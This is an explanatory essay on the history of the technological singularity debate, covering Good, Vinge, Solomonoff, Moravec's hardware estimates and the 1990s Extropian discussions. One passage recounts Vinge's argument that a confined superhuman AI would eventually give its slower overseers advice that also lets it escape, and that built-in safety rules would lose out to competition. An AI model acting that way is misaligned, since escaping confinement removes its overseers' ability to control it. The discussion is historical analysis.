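# The technological singularity in the AI community: the debate since the early 1990s

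## What is the technological singularity, and where did the idea come from?

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point after which greater-than-human intelligence drives change that people can no longer predict or control. In most versions of the idea, this happens because people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine designs a better one, and so on. The statistician I. J. Good named this process the "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Someone can expect an intelligence explosion without expecting a singularity, since machines might improve one another quickly while people can still predict and control the resulting changes.

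Recursive self-improvement is the process behind an intelligence explosion. An AI system improves AI systems, including its own successors, and each gain helps produce the next. This need not lead to an explosion, because the process peters out if each gain is smaller and harder to get than the last. Superintelligence means an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar and means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. Forecasters differ on which tasks to include, so a predicted date for AGI means little unless the forecaster specifies what would count as AGI.

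Writers have often used these terms more loosely. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treated "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as names for the same chain of events, in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. In the same volume, *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) described the singularity as an event or phase that would radically change human civilisation, and listed genetic engineering and nanotechnology alongside AI among the technologies that might cause it.

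### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The word "singularity" came from mathematics. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite, and comes arbitrarily close to every value. Later writers have drawn a good deal from Ulam's sentence, but it is a paraphrase that mentions neither computers nor intelligence, and Ulam did not say which of the two men chose the word.

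Good (1965) brought machines into the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The paper grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, the second in the AI sessions of an engineering conference, according to a note in the paper reprinted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. People would then need to invent nothing more, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

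The first steps of Good's argument hold almost by definition, but his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow does not. Even if a machine can design a better one, the explosion depends on how much better the new machine is, how soon it arrives, and whether the next improvement is as large. Good spent most of the paper on a theory of how groups of brain cells might store memory and meaning, because he thought the builders of such a machine would need to understand the brain, or thought, or both. He opened with the claim that human survival depended on building the machine early, and he considered it more probable than not that one would exist before the twentieth century ended.

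Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist who also wrote science fiction, connected Ulam's word with Good's machine. In an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the space-time at the centre of a black hole. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces the passage and gives no earlier printed use. As a novelist, Vinge also worried that nobody could write a realistic story set more than a century ahead without an intervening nuclear war to hold back progress.

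Vinge told the magazine *Locus* in 2001 that he had first used the phrase on a panel in 1982, and that von Neumann's notion was "not quite the same thing". Both men expected a future that nobody could know in advance, but von Neumann, as Vinge read him, thought technological progress in general would produce it, while Vinge thought the cause would be the creation of something smarter than people. The *Omni* piece is sometimes misdated. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* dates it to January 1993, the year of his better-known essay for a NASA symposium, but Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists it under January 1983 as his first published piece on the subject.

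### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

A quantity can grow fast for ever without meeting a singularity in the mathematician's sense. Let x stand for some measure of technology and suppose that it grows in proportion to its own size:

dx/dt = kx, which gives x = x₀·e^(kt)

Here x₀ is the starting value and k is a constant. The doubling time never changes, and x is finite at every date. From every point on the curve, past growth looks gentle and future growth looks steep, so no point is special.

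Suppose instead that growth goes with the square of x, as it might if better technology both supplied more researchers and made each of them more productive:

dx/dt = kx², which gives x = x₀/(1 − k·x₀·t)

The denominator falls to zero at t = 1/(k·x₀), and x becomes infinite. The first doubling takes 1/(2k·x₀), and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, infinitely many doublings fit into that finite time. With x₀ = 1 and k = 0.1 per year, x becomes infinite after 10 years.

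| Year | dx/dt = kx | dx/dt = kx² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite |

Halfway to the singularity the two columns are still close enough that rough historical data would hardly tell them apart.

Both cases belong to one family of equations, dx/dt = kx^φ, which Sandberg (2009) discusses in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Growth is exponential when φ = 1, and x reaches infinity at a finite date when φ is above 1. Some economists have excluded values above 1 because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg thinks this is too strict. Theories of gravity also contain infinities, which physicists take to mark the limits of the theory. A growth equation may likewise fit the past and the near future and fail only close to the singular point, where some neglected factor takes over. A small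 change in the equation can determine whether growth becomes infinite in finite time. In one of Sandberg's examples, x stays finite at every date if it grows at a rate of x(1 + log x), but not if it grows at a rate of x(1 + log² x). Measures of technology are not nearly exact enough to show which of those two equations describes actual growth.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

Two years after the *Omni* piece, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff put dates on such a curve, though he did not use the word "singularity". According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he had spent the whole summer at the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that gave the field its name. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) listed the milestones he expected after Dartmouth: a general theory of problem solving, a machine that could usefully work on its own improvement, one that could read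 almost any English text, one with roughly human ability in fields such as mathematics and science, one as capable as the whole computer science community, and finally one many times more capable.

His mathematics concerns the last stretch. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and R the rate of spending on AI computers. Then:

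dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

The upper equation describes buying: the community grows by the money spent times what the money buys. The lower one describes research, with computing per dollar improving at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A at (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that a community of the original size would double computing per dollar every four years, as he took it to be doing in 1985. Twice the community would need two years. Since the lower equation means that dx/dt = A·c·x, dividing it by the upper one gives dx/dc = A·c/R. Integrating, and putting the result back into the upper equation, yields

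dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

The equation now contains the square of c, so c becomes infinite at a finite date. Solomonoff put that date 4.62 years after the start for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. An exact solution gives slightly earlier dates, at 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years. Cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback rather than the money.

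To find the starting date, he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, his stand-in for the computer science community, would then cost 100 billion dollars. If the price halved every four years, they would cost about 100 million dollars in 2025. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which puts the "infinity point" about 11 years later, around 2036.

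Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, and instead expected growth of at least a hundredfold within the 11 years. But in his own equation, c takes almost ten years to reach 10 and reaches 100 only about six weeks before the infinity point, so the hundredfold estimate relies on the equations almost until the point where he stopped trusting them.

The derivation also depends on software, which cheaper hardware does not provide. Somebody must have worked out how to make a machine think by 2025, when a brain's worth of computing is available. Solomonoff allowed 1 to 50 years for the general theory alone, which he called the most critical bottleneck. He also assumed that a trained machine can be copied at trivial cost and that research output rises in proportion to computing power. In an afterthought, he suggested that output would rise faster, because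 the parts of one large machine communicate better than separate scientists do.

The predicted infinity depends mostly on the research equation, which assumes that a given number of researchers improves computing by the same percentage every year, for ever. If they improve it by the same absolute amount every year instead (dx/dt = A·c), the system grows exponentially and doesn't reach infinity at any date. If computing per dollar hits a ceiling, the artificial community grows only linearly. Solomonoff recognised this weakness. Valves, transistors and integrated circuits had each arrived in time to keep costs falling, but for the technologies after those, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

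### One word, several claims

Vinge's black hole analogy and Solomonoff's equation express different ideas, but later speakers have tended to treat them as one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), divided ideas about the singularity into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a stronger one.

- **Accelerating change.** Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. In the strong form the curves are smooth enough to date inventions in advance, AI among them. Yudkowsky's leading example was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did publish dates.
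- **Event horizon.** Minds smarter than people will make a future different in kind from anything before it. In the strong form that future is wholly unpredictable, since to know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, one would have to play as well as Deep Blue. This is Vinge's school, and by Yudkowsky's account the original meaning of the term.
- **Intelligence explosion.** Intelligence produces technology, and technology that raises intelligence closes the loop. In the strong form each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until physical limits intervene. Here he placed Good and himself.

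Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong ones tend to conflict. For example, extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both the event horizon, which implies that such a forecast is impossible, and the intelligence explosion, which would have broken the trend long before then. The chess example is also weaker than it looks, because a beginner who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict who will win. Solomonoff's paper describes an intelligence explosion but no event horizon. He expected very intelligent machines to forecast the results of social action far better than people ever had.

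Sandberg counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature, including a crisis brought on by growing complexity, a shift to a new form of organisation, and the inflexion point at which progress stops speeding up and begins to slow. The last is close to the opposite of what most people mean. He found the same three groupings dominant and credited the philosopher Nick Bostrom with noting them first, in 1998. He also listed literal infinite progress but remarked that few if any writers find it plausible, so the objection that nothing physical can become infinite applies to a view almost nobody holds.

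### AI around 1990

Few of these ideas fit the mood of AI research at the time. The boom of the 1980s had rested on expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. Solomonoff complained in 1985 that their commercial success was drawing graduate students away from general theory. *A History of AI* quotes Drew McDermott telling a conference session in 1984 of a "deep unease" among researchers that expectations were too high and would end in disaster. The market for Lisp machines, the specialised computers on which much AI software ran, collapsed in 1987, according to the archived encyclopaedia article *AI winter*, named after the usual term for the slump. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh writes that investors then stopped funding start-ups, research grants became harder to win, and attendance at AI conferences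 fell from its peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. Universities mostly kept their AI courses and established professors, but ambitions shrank. Haigh quotes Rodney Brooks, a robot builder who later ran the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology: "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more."

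## What did Vernor Vinge claim in 1993, and what did AI researchers then believe?

In March 1993, while AI research was still in its slump, NASA's Lewis Research Center held a symposium on the science and technology that space exploration would need over the next thousand years. According to NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), the four keynote speakers included Vinge and Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Vinge's paper was about the next thirty years.

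In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years already, so Vinge also gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in March 2023, but as of 2026 the 2030 date has not passed. He gave no probabilities, so it is unclear how confident he was.

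### Four routes and a runaway

Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and more intelligent than people. A large network and its users might wake up as a single mind. People might work so closely with computers that the pair counted as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. He took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, but the first three need better hardware and would all stall if computers stopped improving. His dates rested largely on the steady growth of computing power, for which he cited Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988).

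Vinge argued for this runaway growth in intelligence by comparing it with evolution. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because each variation has to be tried out in the real world. People can test ideas in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such tests much faster would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. It would also create still more intelligent minds, each in less time than the last, which is Good's intelligence explosion. Vinge expected this to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who set it off, and imagined them protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters". He also expected it to happen faster than any earlier technical revolution.

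The comparison supports the claim that a faster way of testing ideas can speed up progress enormously. But engineers also have to build a new chip or engine and try it out, and thinking faster doesn't shorten the time a factory takes to make it. Vinge relied on simulation to avoid this delay, though a simulation can only be as good as the knowledge that people or machines have put into it.

### Why he thought nobody could stop it

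Vinge argued that the singularity will happen if it can. Even if every government understood and feared the threat, work would continue, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or artistic advantage. He thought a law against it would only ensure that someone else got there first. This is hard to reconcile with his next claim, that nobody could control a superhuman machine, because a government that believed this would see little advantage in building one. His argument about competition still holds if progress comes in small steps that each bring an advantage, so that nobody recognises the last safe one, but Vinge did not spell this out.

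Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote about nanotechnology, had suggested confining superhuman machines, either physically or with built-in rules, and using their results only after people had examined them. Vinge considered physical confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do, so that a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about 32 seconds of the masters' time. He had little doubt that, over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would come up with helpful advice that also happened to open the door. The escape depends on the masters following advice they do not fully understand. They could refuse, but they would then lose much of the benefit of having the machine.

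Vinge also applied his argument from competition to rules built into the machine, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He expected that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable than an unrestricted one, and that competitors would prefer the more capable machine.

Vinge called a mind "weakly superhuman" if it was human in kind but much faster. A strongly superhuman mind would be different in kind. He suggested that running a dog's mind at high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life would probably not produce any human insight. Strongly superhuman minds might copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate far faster than speech allows. Vinge thought that ideas of good and evil made for separate, unchanging individuals would not fit such beings, which is why the future looked so strange to him even if everything went well.

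Vinge thought human extinction was possible if the singularity went badly, and he was not sure that was the most frightening possibility. He also pictured human-level minds serving as components of larger machines, some so single-minded that a person like them in 1993 would have been put in a mental hospital. Still, he thought people had some influence over how the process began. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can start, but admitted that the right nudge might not be obvious.

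### Intelligence amplification

Vinge used the term "intelligence amplification" for reaching superhuman ability by joining people to computers and networks. He thought this would very likely be much easier than building an AI from nothing, because the human brain already contains solutions to the hardest problems. He also thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test.

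Most of his proposals suited an ordinary computer science department. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a person and a computer, artists to work with programs that generate images, and engineers to let people use a network away from a desk. The Internet was progressing fastest. In the NASA paper he added that it might bring about the singularity before anything else did. That remark is missing from the magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), which *Whole Earth Review* published that winter. He was more cautious about direct links to the brain. Even 100 bits per second would help some stroke patients, and a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million, but surgeons would have to place an enormous number of electrodes with great precision.

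Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building AI, but he could not. An informal reviewer warned him that amplified individuals would form a sinister elite. People also carry competitive instincts from millions of years of evolution, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human one.

### What he expected to see on the way

Vinge expected critics of machine intelligence to get favorable press until computers matched the power of the brain. As the singularity approached, he expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, leaving the truly productive jobs to a shrinking elite. He thought this had already begun, since programs for symbolic mathematics and computer-aided design were sparing people routine work, and that long-predicted technological unemployment was finally arriving. He also expected new ideas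 to spread faster. He recalled that when he began writing, his ideas took decades to reach the wider culture, whereas by 1993 they seemed to take about eighteen months, though he allowed that his imagination might be fading with age. Neither sign is specific to a singularity, because ordinary automation can also put people out of work and better communications can also spread ideas faster.

Vinge was more exact about the signs that the singularity would not happen. If machines could not think, or if the brain was far more powerful than most researchers supposed, he expected growth in hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because computers would be too complicated for people to keep improving and no machine could take over the design work. People would have some very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up" on them. They would probably call it a golden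 age, and it would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

Vinge named the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle as thinkers whose arguments, if correct, might lead to this outcome, but only Penrose's would. Penrose held that human mathematical insight goes beyond anything a computer can calculate, which would limit what machines can achieve. Searle held that a computer can follow rules for handling symbols without understanding what they mean. Even if Searle was right, a computer that designed better computers without understanding anything could still set off an intelligence explosion.

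### The workshop at Thinking Machines

Vinge drew specialists' opinions from a workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", which Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992. The company built supercomputers that divided their work among many processors. According to *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* (1995), it led its market in 1990, with sales of about $65 million, and promised in a brochure "a truly intelligent machine" that would be proud of its makers. It went bankrupt in 1994.

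Participants generally agreed that minds can exist in things other than living brains and that algorithms are central to them. They disagreed about how much computing a brain does. A minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would reach hardware parity, performing as many operations per second as a brain, in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than researchers generally believed, in which case the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion.

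Vinge did not name the participants or say how many there were, and his source was a personal communication from Kurt Thearling. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kurt Thearling* describes him as an electrical engineer who worked on data mining, simulated life and parallel chess programs while at the company. People who attended a workshop with that title, at that company, were hardly representative of AI researchers. Their disagreement is still informative, because even people who expected thinking machines differed by a factor of ten million about how much hardware was needed.

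Because computing power grows exponentially, large differences between estimates of the brain's computing power lead to smaller differences between predicted dates. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) assumed a thousandfold improvement every twenty years, or a doubling every two years. He also estimated that the brain was ten thousand times as powerful as a Cray 2, a leading supercomputer. By 1998 he estimated that the doubling time had been 18 months in the 1980s and had since fallen to about a year. The table applies these rates from 1992 onwards.

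| Brain's lead over the largest computers of 1992 | Parity if power doubles every 2 years | Every 18 months | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 2012 | 2007 | 2002 |
| 10,000 times | 2019 | 2012 | 2005 |
| 10 billion times | 2058 | 2042 | 2025 |

Even the largest gap closes by 2058 if growth continues. Vinge's conclusion that the singularity might then never come also depends on the assumption that growth would stop early because people could not manage the design work without intelligent machines.

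The majority's range of ten to forty years runs from 2002 to 2032, close to Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030. But Vinge also expected many false starts in developing the software, so that self-aware machines would come only after hardware had substantially surpassed the brain. If hardware matched the brain only late in the majority's range, there would be no time for this delay before his window closed in 2030.

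### How Moravec measured the brain

Moravec wanted to compare a piece of nervous tissue with a computer program that did the same job. He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) reckoned that it sends the brain a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and processes about ten images per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each comparable detection. Matching the retina would therefore take

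1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

By his figures, the brain is 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying by that ratio gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

In *Mind Children*, Moravec had started from the same figure for the retina but reached only 10¹³ for the brain. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, explained that he had first scaled up by the number of neurons and later switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. His 1998 paper gives the retina about 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count would multiply the retina's figure by only 1,000 and give 10¹². Scaling by volume gives a hundred times as much. If computing power doubles every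 two years, that puts the date when computers match the brain about 13 years later.

Moravec used chess to support his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue's chess power equaled about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction. If the brain had ten times the power he estimated, a three-hundredth would have explained the result equally well.

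The last step was to extend the growth of computing power. By Moravec's account, AI programs could use about 500 MIPS by 1998, so they needed a 200,000-fold increase, or between 17 and 18 doublings. Doubling every year would achieve this by about 2016, every 18 months by 2024, and every two years by 2033. Moravec expected home computers to reach the target before 2030. He focused on cheap machines because he saw no reason to tie up a 20-million-dollar supercomputer doing what millions of people could already do. In *Mind Children*, he had expected a 10-million-dollar supercomputer to reach his earlier, lower target before 2010 and a 1,000-dollar personal computer to reach it by 2030. His estimate of the brain then rose tenfold, but the date for a personal computer hardly changed, because the price of computing had fallen faster than he had assumed. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he called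 the step from a small piece of tissue to the whole brain "a risky extrapolation".

### Hardware without software

Moravec's calculation starts with detecting edges and movement. Programmers had already written programs for this, so they could count the instructions, but nobody had programs for most of what the rest of the brain does. His total allows each neuron about 1,000 instructions per second, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He was assuming very efficient programs that reproduce the combined effect of about a thousand neurons without simulating each one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) that if engineers can find such shortcuts only by first building a whole brain, the shortcuts will arrive after human-level AI. A computer could therefore reach Moravec's figure before anyone knew how to make it think,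 and the programs that people did know how to write might need far more computing power.

Moravec replied to doubts about software by pointing to the history of AI. Computers of 1 MIPS could follow a white line, those of 10 MIPS could track more complex patches of an image, and those of 100 MIPS could follow a road. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but AI researchers bought cheaper machines as prices fell, and their programs kept running at around 1 MIPS. Moravec blamed this for much of AI's slow progress. From 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and computers became much better at recognising print and speech.

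This is good evidence that lack of computing power had held back machine vision and hearing, but weaker evidence about common sense. In 1991 Moravec himself described how a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no knowledge of people, diseases or bicycles. Adding everyday knowledge would overwhelm such programs on the computers of the time, since each new fact could interact with all the others. If every added fact doubled the work, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more facts.

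John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and was Moravec's adviser, held almost the opposite view. By Moravec's account, McCarthy wrote in many essays that existing computers were powerful enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers on his website, he wrote that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary and that nobody could therefore predict when human-level AI would come. Solomonoff had also regarded theory as the main bottleneck, but he still calculated a date.

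Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expected intelligent machines but thought poorly of the methods then in use. In *Logical vs. Analogical*, Minsky (1991) called the field of AI immature. He wrote that logic-based programs had become too rigid to deal with exceptions to rules, and that neural network researchers were trying to give their systems as little built-in structure as possible. In "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?" (*Scientific American*, October 1994), he nevertheless predicted that people would eventually use nanotechnology to replace their brains. He answered yes to the title's question, because the robots would be our children.

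At the same laboratory, Rodney Brooks had remarked that nobody talked about replicating the full range of human intelligence any more, but in 1993 he began a project that aimed at something close to it. He and his colleagues proposed a humanoid robot called Cog, with moving eyes, hearing, a voice, skilful hands and "the beginnings of language", all controlled by a large, continuously running computer. They also hoped the work would help reconcile their theories with neuroscience. Ambitious work on human-like machines thus continued through the slump, but the language ability that Cog's builders hoped for was far short of the superhuman intelligence that Vinge thought might be only twelve years away.

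### How far Vinge stood from the field

Vinge taught at San Diego State University and was not a professional AI researcher, but some AI researchers had already published much of what he said. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) wrote that computers were a million times less powerful than the brain, that engineers could close the gap in ten years, and that intelligent machines would be the final step in a revolution in the nature of life. Of the speakers whose views Christianity Today's *ramifications of artificial intelligence* reported eight years later, Moravec caused perhaps the greatest stir, with his talk of superintelligent beings replacing humans. Danny Hillis, the founder of Thinking Machines, also described part of the feedback loop. According to Edge's *Something That Goes Beyond Ourselves*, he thought that fast computers let people design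 better and faster ones more quickly, and he compared this with the evolution of intelligence.

Vinge's essay differed most from this earlier work in that he expected a more sudden change and had less trust in anyone's ability to control it. Moravec predicted in 1991 that robots would have the brainpower of a reptile between 2000 and 2010, learn in the following decade, rehearse their actions in simulation by 2030 and reason by 2040. Only after 2050 would machines be able to replace people in every essential task. Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* again gave 2050 as the date when machines would start to rival human intelligence, some two decades after he expected cheap hardware to be powerful enough. Vinge, by contrast, allowed for a runaway lasting days or months. Moravec was also more at ease with the result, and wrote in 1991 that humanity might have produced a worthy successor.

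By Moravec's account, many experienced AI researchers thought even his timetable absurdly short. He wrote in 1998 that they scoffed at the idea of fully intelligent machines within a few decades and found a few centuries more believable. He did not name or count them, and he was arguing against them, so his remark is not evidence of how common the view was. His colleagues' objections do seem to have changed since 1974, when he first wrote up his estimate of the brain's computing power. He recalled that they thought it horribly pessimistic then, because it implied that their computers were a million times too slow.

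## Who debated the singularity on the mailing lists of the 1990s?

Much of the early debate about Vinge's idea took place on an email list run by the Extropy Institute. The philosopher Max More co-founded the institute to promote extropianism, which holds that people should use technology to extend their lives, intelligence and freedom without fixed limits. Tabarrok (2023), in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, describes the members as libertarians and technological optimists. According to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, about 2,000 people posted 130,000 messages over roughly eight years, on subjects from Mars and morality to freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them.

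Nobody seems to have recorded the members' occupations, so the share who worked in AI is unknown. Most of the best-known members came from other fields. Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo worked on cryptography, Robin Hanson was an economist, and More and Nick Bostrom were philosophers. Novelists read the list too. In a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, More recalled Charles Stross saying that the ideas in his novel *Accelerando* came from years of reading the list.

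Some accounts also place famous AI figures on the mailing list. Tabarrok names Marvin Minsky, and *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* repeats a Wikipedia list that includes both Minsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Neither account cites a message by either man. Hans Moravec comes up in the 1998 debates only because other people cited him. Any of the three may have read the mailing list without posting, but none wrote any of the messages discussed below.

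AI researchers could also argue online in public Usenet discussion groups such as comp.ai and comp.ai.philosophy. Little sign of a singularity debate has turned up there, and nothing on the scale of the Extropians' discussions. This is only weak evidence that researchers were indifferent, because Usenet archives are incomplete and researchers also argued at conferences. Vinge recalled that at AAAI-82, the American AI association's 1982 conference, the discussion turned to a superhuman intelligence made up of people and their machines, and someone in the audience said he figured it had happened centuries ago.

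### An early pamphlet and an early sceptic

In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught seventeen-year-old, published the essay *Staring into the Singularity* on his website. He supposed that researchers double the speed of computers every two years. If computers as capable as people took over the research, their first doubling would also take two years. They would then work twice as fast, so each later doubling would take half as long as the one before. This is the same pattern of growth as in dx/dt = kx², and speed would become infinite after four years.

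Several Extropians had published dated predictions the year before. In November 1996 Yudkowsky asked the list to help him write a pamphlet for the public titled "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough". In *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, Finney (1996) went through Yudkowsky's outline point by point. Finney wrote that people had been predicting breakthroughs in AI since the 1950s, but that progress had been "almost non-existant". He thought it very uncertain that either AI or uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer) would arrive within three decades. He also doubted that nanotechnology would come soon, because it is very hard to build a machine that assembles things atom by atom without already having one.

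Finney's verdict on AI was too harsh for narrow tasks such as chess and speech recognition, but his point about feedback has held up better. Engineers already used fast computers to design faster ones, and he thought this was why computing power grew exponentially. If so, using computers to improve computers need not produce anything more sudden than the growth people already knew. He still found Yudkowsky's outline plausible as a big picture of human history.

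### Hanson's symposium of 1998

Hanson thought conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to test anyone's argument, so in 1998 he organised one about Vinge's version alone. He was then a health policy researcher at Berkeley, and had worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA before he became an economist. In *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, Hanson (1998) told the list that he had invited 34 people to write up to 1,500 words each, and that 13 had done so. Vinge would reply, and anyone could then join an open discussion, which ran from 6 to 20 September.

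*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists everyone Hanson invited to comment, including himself. Minsky, Moravec, I. J. Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the economist Hal Varian and the biologist Gunther Stent were invited but did not send commentaries. The 13 people who did were the novelists Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick, the philosophers Bostrom and More, the quantum physicist Michael Nielsen, Hanson, Yudkowsky, Alexander Chislenko, Peter McCluskey, Mitchell Porter, Damien Sullivan, and Anders Sandberg, who later surveyed models of the singularity. None was an established AI researcher, though Chislenko was designing a market of software agents and Yudkowsky was writing about how to program a self-improving AI.

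Most of these commentators accepted that someone could build a machine as intelligent as a person, but objected to what Vinge said would come next. He remarked that in most of his earlier conversations, people had doubted that anyone could build such a machine.

### Could people understand posthumans?

Vinge had compared people trying to understand posthumans with goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson thought the comparison failed because goldfish cannot think abstractly. People can, and they already have sciences that describe minds in general, so he saw little reason to think that a new kind of mind could not be explained to them. Sullivan went further and argued that a person with enough time and memory can carry out any procedure that a computer can, so a greater mind might be faster and larger without having any thought that a person could never follow. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: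 Human AI to superhuman*, responded by asking whether a trained, immortal chimpanzee that simulated a human brain by hand would understand the brain's thoughts. Carrying out the steps of the simulation is clearly not enough to understand those thoughts.

Bostrom pointed out that total unpredictability would leave people no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since nobody could tell which actions would help. He thought people could predict a good deal from a machine's values. Unless its builders made a serious mistake, the machine would share their values, keep those values, and reshape the world to suit them. Nielsen looked for limits that would bind any machine. For example, relativity makes faster-than-light signals very unlikely, and computer scientists have proved that some problems are impractical even for quantum computers.

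In the open discussion, Finney gave the more modest example of a butterfly. It knows almost nothing about human life, but it avoids large animals, which saves it from some people who want to catch it. People might likewise be able to predict a few simple things about posthumans. Such predictions would be useful but limited, just as a butterfly cannot foresee that someone will plough up its meadow.

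Vinge partly conceded, reducing his position to two points: that superhuman intelligence was plausible within years if technical progress continued, and that it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than before. He now thought the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, with vast unconscious machinery beneath it providing extraordinarily good intuition. He still leaned towards the stronger claim that superhumans would be unknowable, but admitted he had no decisive argument for it. On 7 September Hanson wrote that this had mostly satisfied him and that the central issue was now timing.

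### Could one AI outrun the economy?

Hanson thought most people would accept that their descendants might build superhuman machines and an unimaginable world over the next billion years, but Vinge expected the machines within a few decades and the new world within a few years after that. Hanson took Vinge's comparison with evolution to mean that progress speeds up when processors do. He objected that progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over a century without much increase in economic growth.

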